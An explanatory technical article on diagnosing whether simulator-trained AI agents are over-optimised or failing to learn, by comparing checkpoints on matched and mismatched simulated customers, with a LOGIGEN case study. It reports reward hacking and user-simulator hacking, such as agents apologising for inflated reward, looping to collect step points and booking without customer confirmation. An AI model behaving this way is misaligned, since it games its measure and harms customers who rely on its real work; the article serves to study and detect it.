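# Telling over-optimisation from optimisation failure by testing a policy on matched and mismatched simulators

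## Agents trained in simulators and the two ways their performance can fall

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Much of this training happens in simulators, software that imitates the setting where the program will work, because millions of trial runs on real customers or robots would be slow and costly.

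A program trained in a simulator (an agent) sometimes gets worse at its job the longer it trains, for one of two reasons. The learning process may have broken down, in which case the agent does badly in its own simulator too. Or the learning process may have worked so well that the agent has become fitted to peculiarities of the simulator, and it keeps scoring well there while getting worse at the job. A developer who confuses the two will fix the wrong thing, tuning the algorithm when the simulator needs work or the reverse. Running saved copies of the agent on both its own simulator and a different one helps to tell which has happened.

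### An airline agent and its simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a well-known test of an agent that changes airline bookings. The agent is a language model, a program that generates text. It can call 13 software tools that read or alter the airline's records, which cover 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It also has the airline's written rules. In one task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The rules forbid that, so the agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

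The customer is also a program, called a user simulator. It is a second language model that receives a hidden instruction describing who the customer is and what they want, and it writes the customer's side of the conversation. *τ-bench* is a test, but developers also train agents in environments like it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, treats training with simulated people as a separate category because people are less predictable than software and vaguer about what they want.

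The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing what to do next, given the conversation so far. "Policy" here does not mean the airline's rules. At the end of each conversation, the environment gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned a 1. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint. The simulator the policy trained on is its matched simulator, and any other simulator that behaves differently is a mismatched simulator.

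### What the environment does, and how it scores

A training environment has one part that responds to the agent and another that scores it, and either can be wrong independently of the other. In *τ-bench*, the agent's tool calls change a database, and a simulated customer replies to its messages. The reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 may not mean the agent really succeeded, since it can make the right change without asking the customer to confirm it.

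Simulated customers tend to be wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 language-model simulators, using the same agent throughout. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for the simulator built on GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The participants were role-playing, so the size of the gap may be different for customers with their own money at stake. Still, an agent trained on these simulated customers gets little practice at getting details, such as a reservation number, from someone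 who is terse and annoyed.

The scoring also has faults. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. When the correct outcome is a refusal, the database should stay unchanged, so an idle agent passes. The Princeton page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in grading or specification.

An agent can also score zero for good work. In the successor test τ2-bench, passengers may not change a basic economy flight, but they may upgrade their cabin and then change the flight. According to passages quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's language model of that name found this route for customers, but the grader accepted only a refusal and marked it down. Anthropic advised against using the airline tasks to measure how well models follow rules.

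If a developer changes the simulated customer but keeps the same grader, the comparison can reveal that an agent is fitted to the old customer's habits. It may well not reveal that an agent is fitted to the grader's mistakes, because both tests contain those mistakes.

### Over-optimisation and optimisation failure

Over-optimisation is further training that maintains or raises the score on the matched simulator while performance elsewhere falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from over-fitting. An over-fitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised model does improve at what the developer measures, but the measure was imperfect from the start. The distinction is less clear with simulated customers, because a single simulated customer is both a narrow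 sample of customers and a faulty measure of service.

One possible cause is simulator exploitation, in which an agent gains reward through behaviour that works only because of a flaw or quirk in the simulator. In a standard example, an agent controlling a two-legged figure called the half-cheetah in a physics simulator was supposed to learn to run but learned to cartwheel instead. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* attributes this to over-optimising the simulated environment, and Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* traces such behaviour to "weird features" in the tools that designers build. Similarly, the airline agent might find that its simulated customer accepts any offer that comes with a long enough apology. Researchers call this kind of exploit user-simulator hacking, and the LOGIGEN case below centres on one.

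Over-optimisation can also occur without the agent exploiting the simulator. If the simulated customer always opens with the reservation number, nothing in the reward maintains the agent's habit of asking for it, and the habit can fade over thousands of updates.

Optimisation failure occurs when training does not reach, or does not keep, a good score even on the matched simulator. The cause may be updates that are too large or a reward too rare to learn from. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) shows a typical curve, in which the agent's score climbs and then falls as training continues in the same simulator. A checkpoint saved at the peak still scores well, so the policy has got worse and the simulator has not changed.

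The two failures can also occur in sequence. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the scoring model had accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, which earned it inflated reward, and then training collapsed. A developer who looked only at the last checkpoint would see a broken policy but miss the over-optimisation that came before the collapse.

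### Why the training reward is not enough

Let $J_S(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ in simulator $S$, and $J_D(\pi)$ its average success with the customers it will serve. The developer cares about $J_D$, but the training log records only $J_S$. Two policies that behave identically in every conversation $S$ can produce have the same $J_S$, even if they would treat other customers differently, so more data from $S$ cannot separate them. A rise in $J_S$ from one checkpoint to the next therefore means that the agent has got better at $S$, but not necessarily at serving customers.

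If the matched score $J_S$ falls by more than the usual noise and stays down, that points towards optimisation failure, because over-optimisation by definition leaves the matched score level or rising. A level or rising score is ambiguous, so the developer also needs a mismatched score, measured outside the training simulator. The transfer gap is the matched score minus the mismatched score.

A training run can look healthy and still produce a bad agent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it agree with almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert notes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

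### The hump-shaped curve

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from chat assistants and concern only scoring. Developers want answers that people like, but they cannot ask people to judge every trial answer, so they collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers and train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model then supplies the reward, as a proxy for human judgement. Collecting enough new human judgements to plot a curve of the proxy's accuracy would be expensive.

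In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labelling by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the "gold" standard and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning against a proxy and recorded the gold score as well. The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

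For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting policy's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows during training. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which the gain erodes; both come from fitting the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with height $\beta d^*$. The gain is back to nothing at $e \cdot d^*$, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. (The formula has infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold there.)

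In their fits, $\alpha$ barely depended on the size of the proxy, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a policy could move further against a larger proxy before the decline began. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, which surprised them.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold curve mainly to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, for example, the proxy would reward length without limit, even at lengths where people would have stopped reading. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still select for a high gold score, just less efficiently, and the gold curve would flatten without falling.

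The experiment does not show that this explanation holds for simulated customers, though it extends to them naturally. The experiment's environment consists of a prompt, one answer and a score, so nothing responds to the answer. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and the authors say their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

### What later work found

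*Better Call Reward* (2026) found the basic pattern again in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333, or from 42 correct answers to 28. That sample is small, but the comparison before and after training provides much stronger evidence. Of 320 held-out questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4.

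The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar. Under their simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new proxy, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, so each further round adds less.

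Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given quantity of human feedback can support. In their model, with $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. Past a divergence of about $\log M$, the data cannot support further gains, and continued training risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Over this range, a 500-fold increase in data multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. Their experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, without reinforcement learning, so the result describes what a reward model can support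 rather than how training runs behave.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a policy can perform badly even if its reward model was found to be accurate before training. Their result concerns regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best possible policy's. A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model meets that level and still produces a policy with large regret. This is because the average error covers the data the developer collected, and optimisation moves the policy towards behaviour that is rare in those data, where a large mistake hardly affects the average. Similar problems persist when the developer penalises the policy for straying from its starting point.

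*CriticHack* (2026) found an example of this in a reward model that judges robots from images. The aggregate score hid the model's poor performance on the subset of cases that optimisation then amplified. Similarly, a simulated customer may match recorded conversations closely on average and still be a poor choice for training the airline agent, because the recordings involve different agents from the one that training will produce.

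### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

None of this matters if the goal is to perform well in the simulator itself. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that researchers constantly confuse two aims. Someone who wants the strongest possible Go player is solving a simulator, and may run many copies in parallel, reset the game to any position, and keep the best checkpoint. Someone who uses a simulator as a stand-in for deployment wants to know how an algorithm would learn in a single world with no resets, where every mistake during learning counts, so the right measure is the average reward over all of learning. Their rise-and-fall curve is a good result for the first aim, because the peak checkpoint can be used, but a bad result for the second.

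Dreamer, a system that learned to play Minecraft, is offered as a counterexample to the objection that context always makes the aim clear. Dreamer learns its own model of the game, which makes sense if the aim is to prepare for the real world. But it trained on 64 copies of the game at once, which can't be done in the real world.

The developer of an airline agent trains a policy in simulation and then deploys that same policy to real customers, so the agent belongs to neither group. Vandergrift and colleagues set this use aside as a separate problem, known in robotics as sim-to-real. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a 2025 blog post, calls such a simulator a "digital twin" and says it needs to be a near replica of the real system. A cruder simulator is good enough for debugging a training method whose final policy will learn from real data. Evidence from Zhou and colleagues indicates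 that language-model customers are far from replicas, but developers still use them as digital twins.

The right measure of such an agent is how well each frozen checkpoint performs with customers it did not train on, not its best matched score. The average reward during learning is also irrelevant, because no customer meets the half-trained versions. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests finished agents this way, scoring them with nine user models that were not used in training. Training with a purpose-built user simulator instead of the language model GPT-5.5 improved the overall score with all nine.

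## How the two scores are compared

To tell over-optimisation from optimisation failure, the developer tests the same checkpoints on the matched simulator (A) and a mismatched simulator (B). The developer then divides any drop in score on B into the part that also appears on A and the remainder.

### The procedure

1. While the policy trains on A, save a checkpoint at regular intervals, say every 100 updates.
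2. Choose a set of test tasks that the policy has not trained on, and one rule for scoring them.
3. Freeze each checkpoint, so that it no longer learns, and run it on every test task several times with A playing the customer.
4. Repeat with B playing the customer. Keep the tasks, the software tools, the airline's rules, the limit on conversation length and the scoring rule the same.
5. Plot the average score against the training step, with one curve for each simulator.

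The policy has to be tested on new tasks in both simulators. If A's score came from training tasks and B's from new ones, the gap between the scores would include the effect of anything the policy had memorised about the training tasks.

The reason for keeping one scoring rule can be put mathematically. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved a limit on how far a policy's scores in two environments can differ:

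$$|J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest difference between the rewards that A and B give for the same action in the same situation, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest difference in what happens next. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $C$ is larger when small changes in the situation have large effects on the rewards, the environment's responses or the policy's actions. If A and B use the same scoring rule, $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is zero and any gap must come from how the simulators behave. The formula is not useful for predicting the size of a gap. Its proof assumes that the environment always responds to the same action in the same way, and a language model playing a customer generally does not. In 525 numerical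 tests, the median limit was also about 65 times the actual difference.

Changing the scoring rule can also affect some policies more than others, so a developer cannot assume that it shifts every checkpoint's score by the same amount. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) scored the same robot runs with the original and corrected success checkers of several simulated benchmarks, and the share of verdicts that changed varied from policy to policy.

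If the grader is a language model, it should be a different model from the one used in training, because the policy may have learned to exploit the training grader's mistakes. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses separate sets of judges for training and testing.

### Dividing up a drop

Let $J_A(t)$ and $J_B(t)$ be the scores of the checkpoint saved at step $t$, and let $G(t) = J_A(t) - J_B(t)$ be its transfer gap. Then $J_B(t) = J_A(t) - G(t)$. Writing this out for an earlier step $s$ and a later step $t$, and subtracting, gives

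$$\underbrace{J_B(s) - J_B(t)}_{\text{drop on B}} \;=\; \underbrace{J_A(s) - J_A(t)}_{\text{drop on A}} \;+\; \underbrace{G(t) - G(s)}_{\text{growth of the gap}}.$$

The three training runs below are invented, with success rates in per cent at an early and a late checkpoint. A negative drop means the success rate rose.

| Invented run | Score on A | Score on B | Drop on B | Drop on A | Growth of gap |
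|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap growth explains the drop | 70 → 72 | 60 → 48 | 12 | −2 | 14 |
| The drop on A explains it | 70 → 50 | 60 → 41 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| Both contribute | 70 → 62 | 60 → 45 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

In the run where A goes from 70 to 72, the agent has improved slightly with its own simulated customer and become much worse with the other one. This is the pattern of over-optimisation, and tuning the learning algorithm to raise the score on A would probably not help. In the run where A falls to 50, the agent has become worse by about the same amount with both customers, so the developer should look for a fault in the training. In the run where A falls to 62, each problem accounts for about half the drop, and repairing the training might recover only its half.

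The identity holds for any four numbers, so it cannot show why a gap grew. Simulator exploitation could explain the growth, but so could other causes, including faults in B.

The growth of the gap also combines the random errors of four scores. If each score in the run that ends at 72 and 48 came from 50 independent conversations, the standard error of the 14-point growth would be about 13 points, so the developer would learn very little from it. With 500 conversations per score, the standard error would be about 4 points, but the 7-point growth in the mixed run would still be less than two standard errors from zero. Using the same tasks for every checkpoint usually reduces the error, because a task that is hard for one checkpoint tends to be hard for the next. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training language models by reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) reports that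 a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500.

The choice of checkpoints can also bias the comparison. If the developer picks the early checkpoint because it has the highest score on B, part of that score is probably luck, which makes the early gap look too small and its later growth too large. Scoring the chosen checkpoints on fresh conversations removes this bias, as does choosing the checkpoints in advance. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a study of agents that write weather reports, plots every checkpoint's score on the same 197 test events, averaged over three scoring passes, but bases its main comparisons on the final policies rather than the best intermediate ones.

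### When one simulator is harder than the other

Simulated customers can differ greatly in difficulty even when no training has taken place. *MIMESIS* tested one fixed agent, built on GPT-5.5, with different language models playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations with three leading commercial models, but in roughly 48% with two small models trained only to continue text. A gap of about 35 percentage points between two simulators is therefore not, by itself, evidence of over-optimisation.

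A constant difference in difficulty cancels out of the identity. If B is $c$ points harder than A for every checkpoint, the gap is $c$ at both the start and the end, so its growth is zero. This is the main reason for testing at least two checkpoints.

But the difference may not be constant. *InfoPO* (2026) trained agents with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, then tested them with other models as the user. Stronger models raised scores most on τ2-bench, where a user's mistakes can make a conversation fail even if the agent handled it well. On some tasks, stronger models could also make the task harder because they followed difficult instructions more faithfully. If the effect of switching simulators depends on the task, it can also depend on which tasks a checkpoint has learned to do.

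Suppose B garbles the reservation number in one conversation in five, and the agent always fails when that happens. B's score is then 80% of A's. If training raises A's score from 50 to 70, B's rises from 40 to 56, and the gap grows from 10 to 14 although the agent has learned nothing harmful. But if every improvement on A also improves the score on B, however slightly, B's score cannot fall while A's rises. A fall in B's score while A's rises is therefore better evidence of over-optimisation than the size of the gap.

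### Reading the two curves

The table gives the most likely reading of each combination, assuming that the changes are larger than the noise.

| | B rising | B flat | B falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rising** | The agent is learning things that work with both customers. | New gains work only on A, or B has reached its ceiling. | Over-optimisation. |
| **A flat** | The agent is still improving in ways that A's score does not register. | If both are high, training has levelled off. If both are low, it has failed to get going. | Over-optimisation; the growth of the gap accounts for the whole drop. |
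| **A falling** | Unusual. Check the scoring and whether someone has swapped the simulators. | The agent is losing skills that matter only on A, or B is already near zero. | Optimisation failure if the gap is steady or shrinking; a mixture if it is growing. |

When A rises and B stays flat, the gap grows, but the run does not yet meet the definition of over-optimisation because B has not fallen. The growing gap may be an early warning, since further training no longer improves B.

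A small gap is not evidence of a good policy when both scores are low from the start. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found that several methods that choose their own training levels had small gaps because their agents did badly on both the training and test levels.

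Two low curves usually suggest optimisation failure, but the simulator might also be broken, or the grader might reject correct answers. To check, the developer can test A with a reference policy already known to be good. If that policy also scores badly, the learning algorithm is probably not the main problem.

A flat curve on A rules out a collapse between the two checkpoints, because a collapse would show up as a fall on A, but it does not show that the policy has reached the best possible score on A. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems by several methods and fitted curves to its success on 1,000 held-out problems. Different methods levelled off at different heights. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the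 estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer with only the lower curve would have seen it flatten near 0.52, with no sign that the same model could do better on the same problems.

An agent can be both over-optimised and poorly optimised if its score on A is stuck well below what is possible while its score on B falls. An average that stays flat can also hide changes that cancel out, such as more success with refunds and less with rebookings. Separate curves for each kind of task would show these changes.

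### How far a single checkpoint falls short

Sometimes there is only one checkpoint, and the developer wants to know why it does worse on B than the best possible policy would. Let $J_A^*$ and $J_B^*$ be the best scores that any policy of the same kind could reach on A and on B. For a policy $\pi$,

$$J_B^* - J_B(\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{(J_B^* - J_A^*)}_{\text{difference in best scores}} + \underbrace{(J_A^* - J_A(\pi))}_{\text{optimisation error on A}} + \underbrace{(J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi))}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

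On the right-hand side, $J_A^*$ and $J_A(\pi)$ cancel, leaving the shortfall on the left. When B is the real world, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, call this shortfall the sim-to-real gap. The sim-to-real gap differs from the transfer gap, which compares one policy's scores in two places. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, average a similar shortfall over many simulators to study simulation optimisation bias, the tendency of optimised scores in simulation to be too high.

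The developer can directly measure only one of the three parts, the transfer gap. The optimisation error is at least the policy's distance below the best score any other run has reached on A. If the score is a success rate, the error is at most the policy's distance below 100%. The difference in best scores involves two unknowns, and even its sign may be unclear.

The best scores found so far can serve as estimates of the best possible scores. Suppose, in another invented case, that a checkpoint scores 72 on A and 48 on B. The best run on A has reached 80, and a policy trained directly on B scores 66 there. The checkpoint is then at least 18 points below the best possible score on B. This estimated shortfall of 18 is the sum of the difference in best scores (66 − 80 = −14), the optimisation error (80 − 72 = 8) and the transfer gap (72 − 48 = 24). The transfer gap alone would exaggerate the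 problem, because B seems to be about 14 points harder even for a policy trained on it.

Two checkpoints are easier to interpret than one because $J_A^*$ and $J_B^*$ do not change during training. Subtracting the early checkpoint's split from the late one's cancels both terms and leaves the identity for the drop on B, which contains only scores the developer can measure.

Theoretical work usually splits the shortfall in another way, by asking how B's best policy would do on A. *CyberWorld* (2026), a paper on agents that defend computer networks, uses the standard version. With $\pi_B$ for the best policy on B,

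$$J_B(\pi_B) - J_B(\pi) = \big(J_B(\pi_B) - J_A(\pi_B)\big) + \big(J_A(\pi_B) - J_A(\pi)\big) + \big(J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)\big).$$

If $\pi$ is the best policy on A, the middle bracket cannot be positive, since no policy beats $\pi$ there. Any shortfall on B must then come from differences between the two environments. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that a related formula from earlier work is hard to use in practice, because one of its terms depends on how well an expert policy would do inside a learned model of the environment, which is unknown. The paper derives a new formula that needs only the learned policy's value in the model. A developer who has trained a second policy on B can instead partly get round the problem by running that policy on A. The developer can then measure all three brackets, using the second policy in place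 of the best one.

### Which score to plot

Training may optimise something other than task success. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a customer-service agent for each step that brings a database closer to the correct final state, but counts a task as solved only if the final database matches that state exactly. Partial rewards make learning easier because the agent gets feedback before it can complete a whole task, but they also let the agent earn more reward by getting closer on tasks it still fails.

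In an extreme case, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes an agent in a grid puzzle that earned 0.02 points for each step forward. It walked in circles to collect points and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. Reward can also diverge from success during training, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same when a model earned reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

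Rewards are also hard to compare between runs that use different reward formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three formulas for agents that answer questions by searching. The formula with the highest peak reward, 0.358, had the lowest peak rate of exactly correct answers during training, 20.5%. The other two had peak rewards of 0.314 and 0.216, with peak rates of 21.9% and 21.6%. The differences in accuracy are too small to show that the first formula was worse, especially with a single run of each. But the rewards clearly measured something other than accuracy, because the first formula gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

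The developer should plot task success on both A and B, along with the training reward on A. Comparing reward on A with success on B changes both the simulated customer and the measure, so a gap between the two curves could come from either. Suppose that reward on A rises while success falls by 10 points on both simulators. If the developer plotted only reward on A and success on B, the agent would appear to be overfitted to its simulated customer, while the two success curves without the reward would look like optimisation failure. All three curves together point to a problem with the reward. The algorithm is increasing it, but it no longer tracks task success, and a new simulated customer would not fix that.

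## LOGIGEN: a customer-service agent trained on one simulated user

LOGIGEN, published in March 2026 by Zeng and colleagues at Baidu and Tsinghua University, is a method for generating practice tasks for customer-service agents. Most of the paper covers the tasks and how well agents do after training on them, but one short experiment tests checkpoints on both the simulated customer used in training and an unfamiliar one. The agent's score with the unfamiliar customer rose and then fell sharply, while its score with the familiar one held steady. The researchers attribute this to user-simulator hacking, in which an agent learns to exploit the predictable way one language model plays a customer.

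### The tasks

A LOGIGEN task consists of a database, a set of written rules, a description of the customer, and the correct final state of the database. Language models produce all of these. One model expands a short description of a business into detailed rules and turns the rules into database triggers, small programs that reject forbidden changes. Another fills the database with awkward starting states, such as a trip that is one booking short of the maximum. Two more models then play a customer and an adviser who knows the rules, and the state of the database after their conversation becomes the correct final state. Since the adviser reached that state by permitted steps, the task must be solvable. LOGIGEN includes over 20,000 tasks in eight areas of business.

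In one example, the customer is a company director who wants a backup flight and hotel for a board meeting. Directors may fly business class and don't need a manager's approval for flights under $500. The customer's hidden instructions are to ask for the flight first and not mention the hotel until the agent has summed up the bookings and offered more help. A general prompt tells the customer to write one line at a time, reveal only what the current step requires, and end the conversation once the goal is met.

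### The database check

The reward depends on how close the database is to the correct outcome. Let $D_t$ be the number of differences between the two after turn $t$, and $D_0$ the number at the start. A missing or extra row counts as one difference. A row with the wrong contents counts as two, because the wrong version is extra and the right version is missing. Timestamps and automatically generated identifiers don't count. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the agent's progress is

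$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(D_t, D_0)}{D_0}.$$

The agent receives a reward equal to the change in progress, $P_t - P_{t-1}$, for each successful tool call, and a fixed penalty for each call that the database rejects. If a task requires two new rows, adding the first raises $P$ from 0 to 0.5, so the reward is 0.5. The task counts as solved only when no differences remain.

The training algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times (eight in the main training run), and the algorithm reinforces attempts that scored above the group's average. The variant also reduces credit for any turn that broke a rule or moved the database away from the correct outcome, even if the attempt succeeded.

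An agent can't raise this reward by impressing a judge, because no language model grades the conversation. It can't gain from forbidden changes either, because the triggers block them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of simulated users who agree with an agent's mistakes, so that the agent learns to win their approval without doing the task. In LOGIGEN, the agent gets no reward for the customer's approval unless the database is also right.

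But the agent still depends on the simulated customer, which controls what information the agent gets, when it gets it and when the conversation ends. This makes the customer the most likely thing for the agent to exploit. A question that reliably made the customer mention the hotel early, or describe a preference in the database's own terms, would make the task easier. Using it would be simulator exploitation if it worked only because of how DeepSeek-V3.2, the model playing the customer, follows its instructions.

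The rules in the travel example require the agent to get an explicit yes before each booking, but the database check, like the one in *τ-bench*, doesn't detect whether it did. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every User Says It All* that a similar reward teaches agents to go ahead without asking. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on retail tasks, checking only the final database, and then replaced the customer's "yes" with a marker for inaudible speech. The untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time, while the trained agent went ahead 78% of the time. This habit does little harm with a customer who always agrees, but it could do a lot with one who sometimes changes their mind.

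### Two customers that differ only in temperature

Zeng and colleagues trained two agents on a subset of the LOGIGEN tasks. Both started from Qwen-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters. The paper's main agents first imitated about 3,000 successful conversations, but these two were trained only with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, at temperature 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other.

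Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. The model gives each candidate for the next word a score $z_i$ and then picks one at random, with probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.1, their probabilities are 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. A customer at 0.1 therefore gives nearly the same reply every time it sees the same conversation, while a customer at 1.0 varies its wording and sometimes what it reveals. Both customers still have DeepSeek-V3.2's habits, because temperature only changes how often the less likely replies appear.

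The LOGIGEN researchers tested checkpoints of both agents on τ2-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built as the successor to *τ-bench*. It has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In telecom, the customer also operates a simulated phone and might turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that success in retail and airline still depends on both the final database and what the agent told the customer. The LOGIGEN training reward, however, covers only the database.

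In one set of tests, the matched simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. In the other, the mismatched simulator, GPT-4.1, played the customer. Barres and colleagues also used this OpenAI model for that role. The match with training is not exact, because the test tasks are new and the paper doesn't give the temperature of either test customer.

| Training customer | Training reward | Test score with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Test score with GPT-4.1 |
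|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | Higher, and rises faster | Stays high | Rises, then falls; in retail the peak is near steps 600 to 700 |
| Temperature 1.0 | Lower | Stable | Steady or rising; ends above the other agent |

The paper plots these results without giving numerical values, so it is unknown how large the fall was or how much the transfer gap grew.

### Evidence against a training collapse

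If the training had collapsed, the 0.1 agent would have got worse with both customers. Its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fall, so growth in the transfer gap explains essentially all of the drop with GPT-4.1. The two curves support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that the drop came from the change of customer rather than a failure of optimisation.

Random variation in the test results is also unlikely to explain the fall. The paper's usual procedure is to run each task four times, which would give 460 retail conversations per checkpoint and a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A sharp fall should be clearly larger than that, although the paper gives no error bars.

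The GPT-4.1 customer makes mistakes, but a constant rate of mistakes can't explain why a rising score then fell. Barres and colleagues had annotators check 50 retail conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They found customer errors in 40% of the conversations, and in 12% an error made the task impossible. Errors could explain more of the fall if the agent's later behaviour provoked more of them.

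The 1.0 agent trained on the same kind of tasks and faced the same GPT-4.1 customer, but its score did not fall. This counts against explanations that should affect both agents equally, such as a mismatch between the LOGIGEN tasks and those in τ2-bench.

The main weakness is that Zeng and colleagues report only one training run at each temperature, and runs with identical settings can end with noticeably different scores. Bao and colleagues found a spread of 6.1 points among three runs of one configuration on a different set of booking tasks.

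Bao and colleagues also ran a small experiment much like the LOGIGEN one, in which an apparent dependence on one simulated customer disappeared. They trained agents on τ2-bench's retail tasks with either OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or its larger gpt-oss-120b simulating the customer. They then tested each agent with both simulated customers after four and eight passes through the training tasks.

| Training customer | Passes | Success with own customer (%) | Success with other customer (%) | Transfer gap |
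|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2 | 36.3 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1 | 44.1 | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 45.1 | 37.3 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 44.1 | 46.1 | −2.0 |

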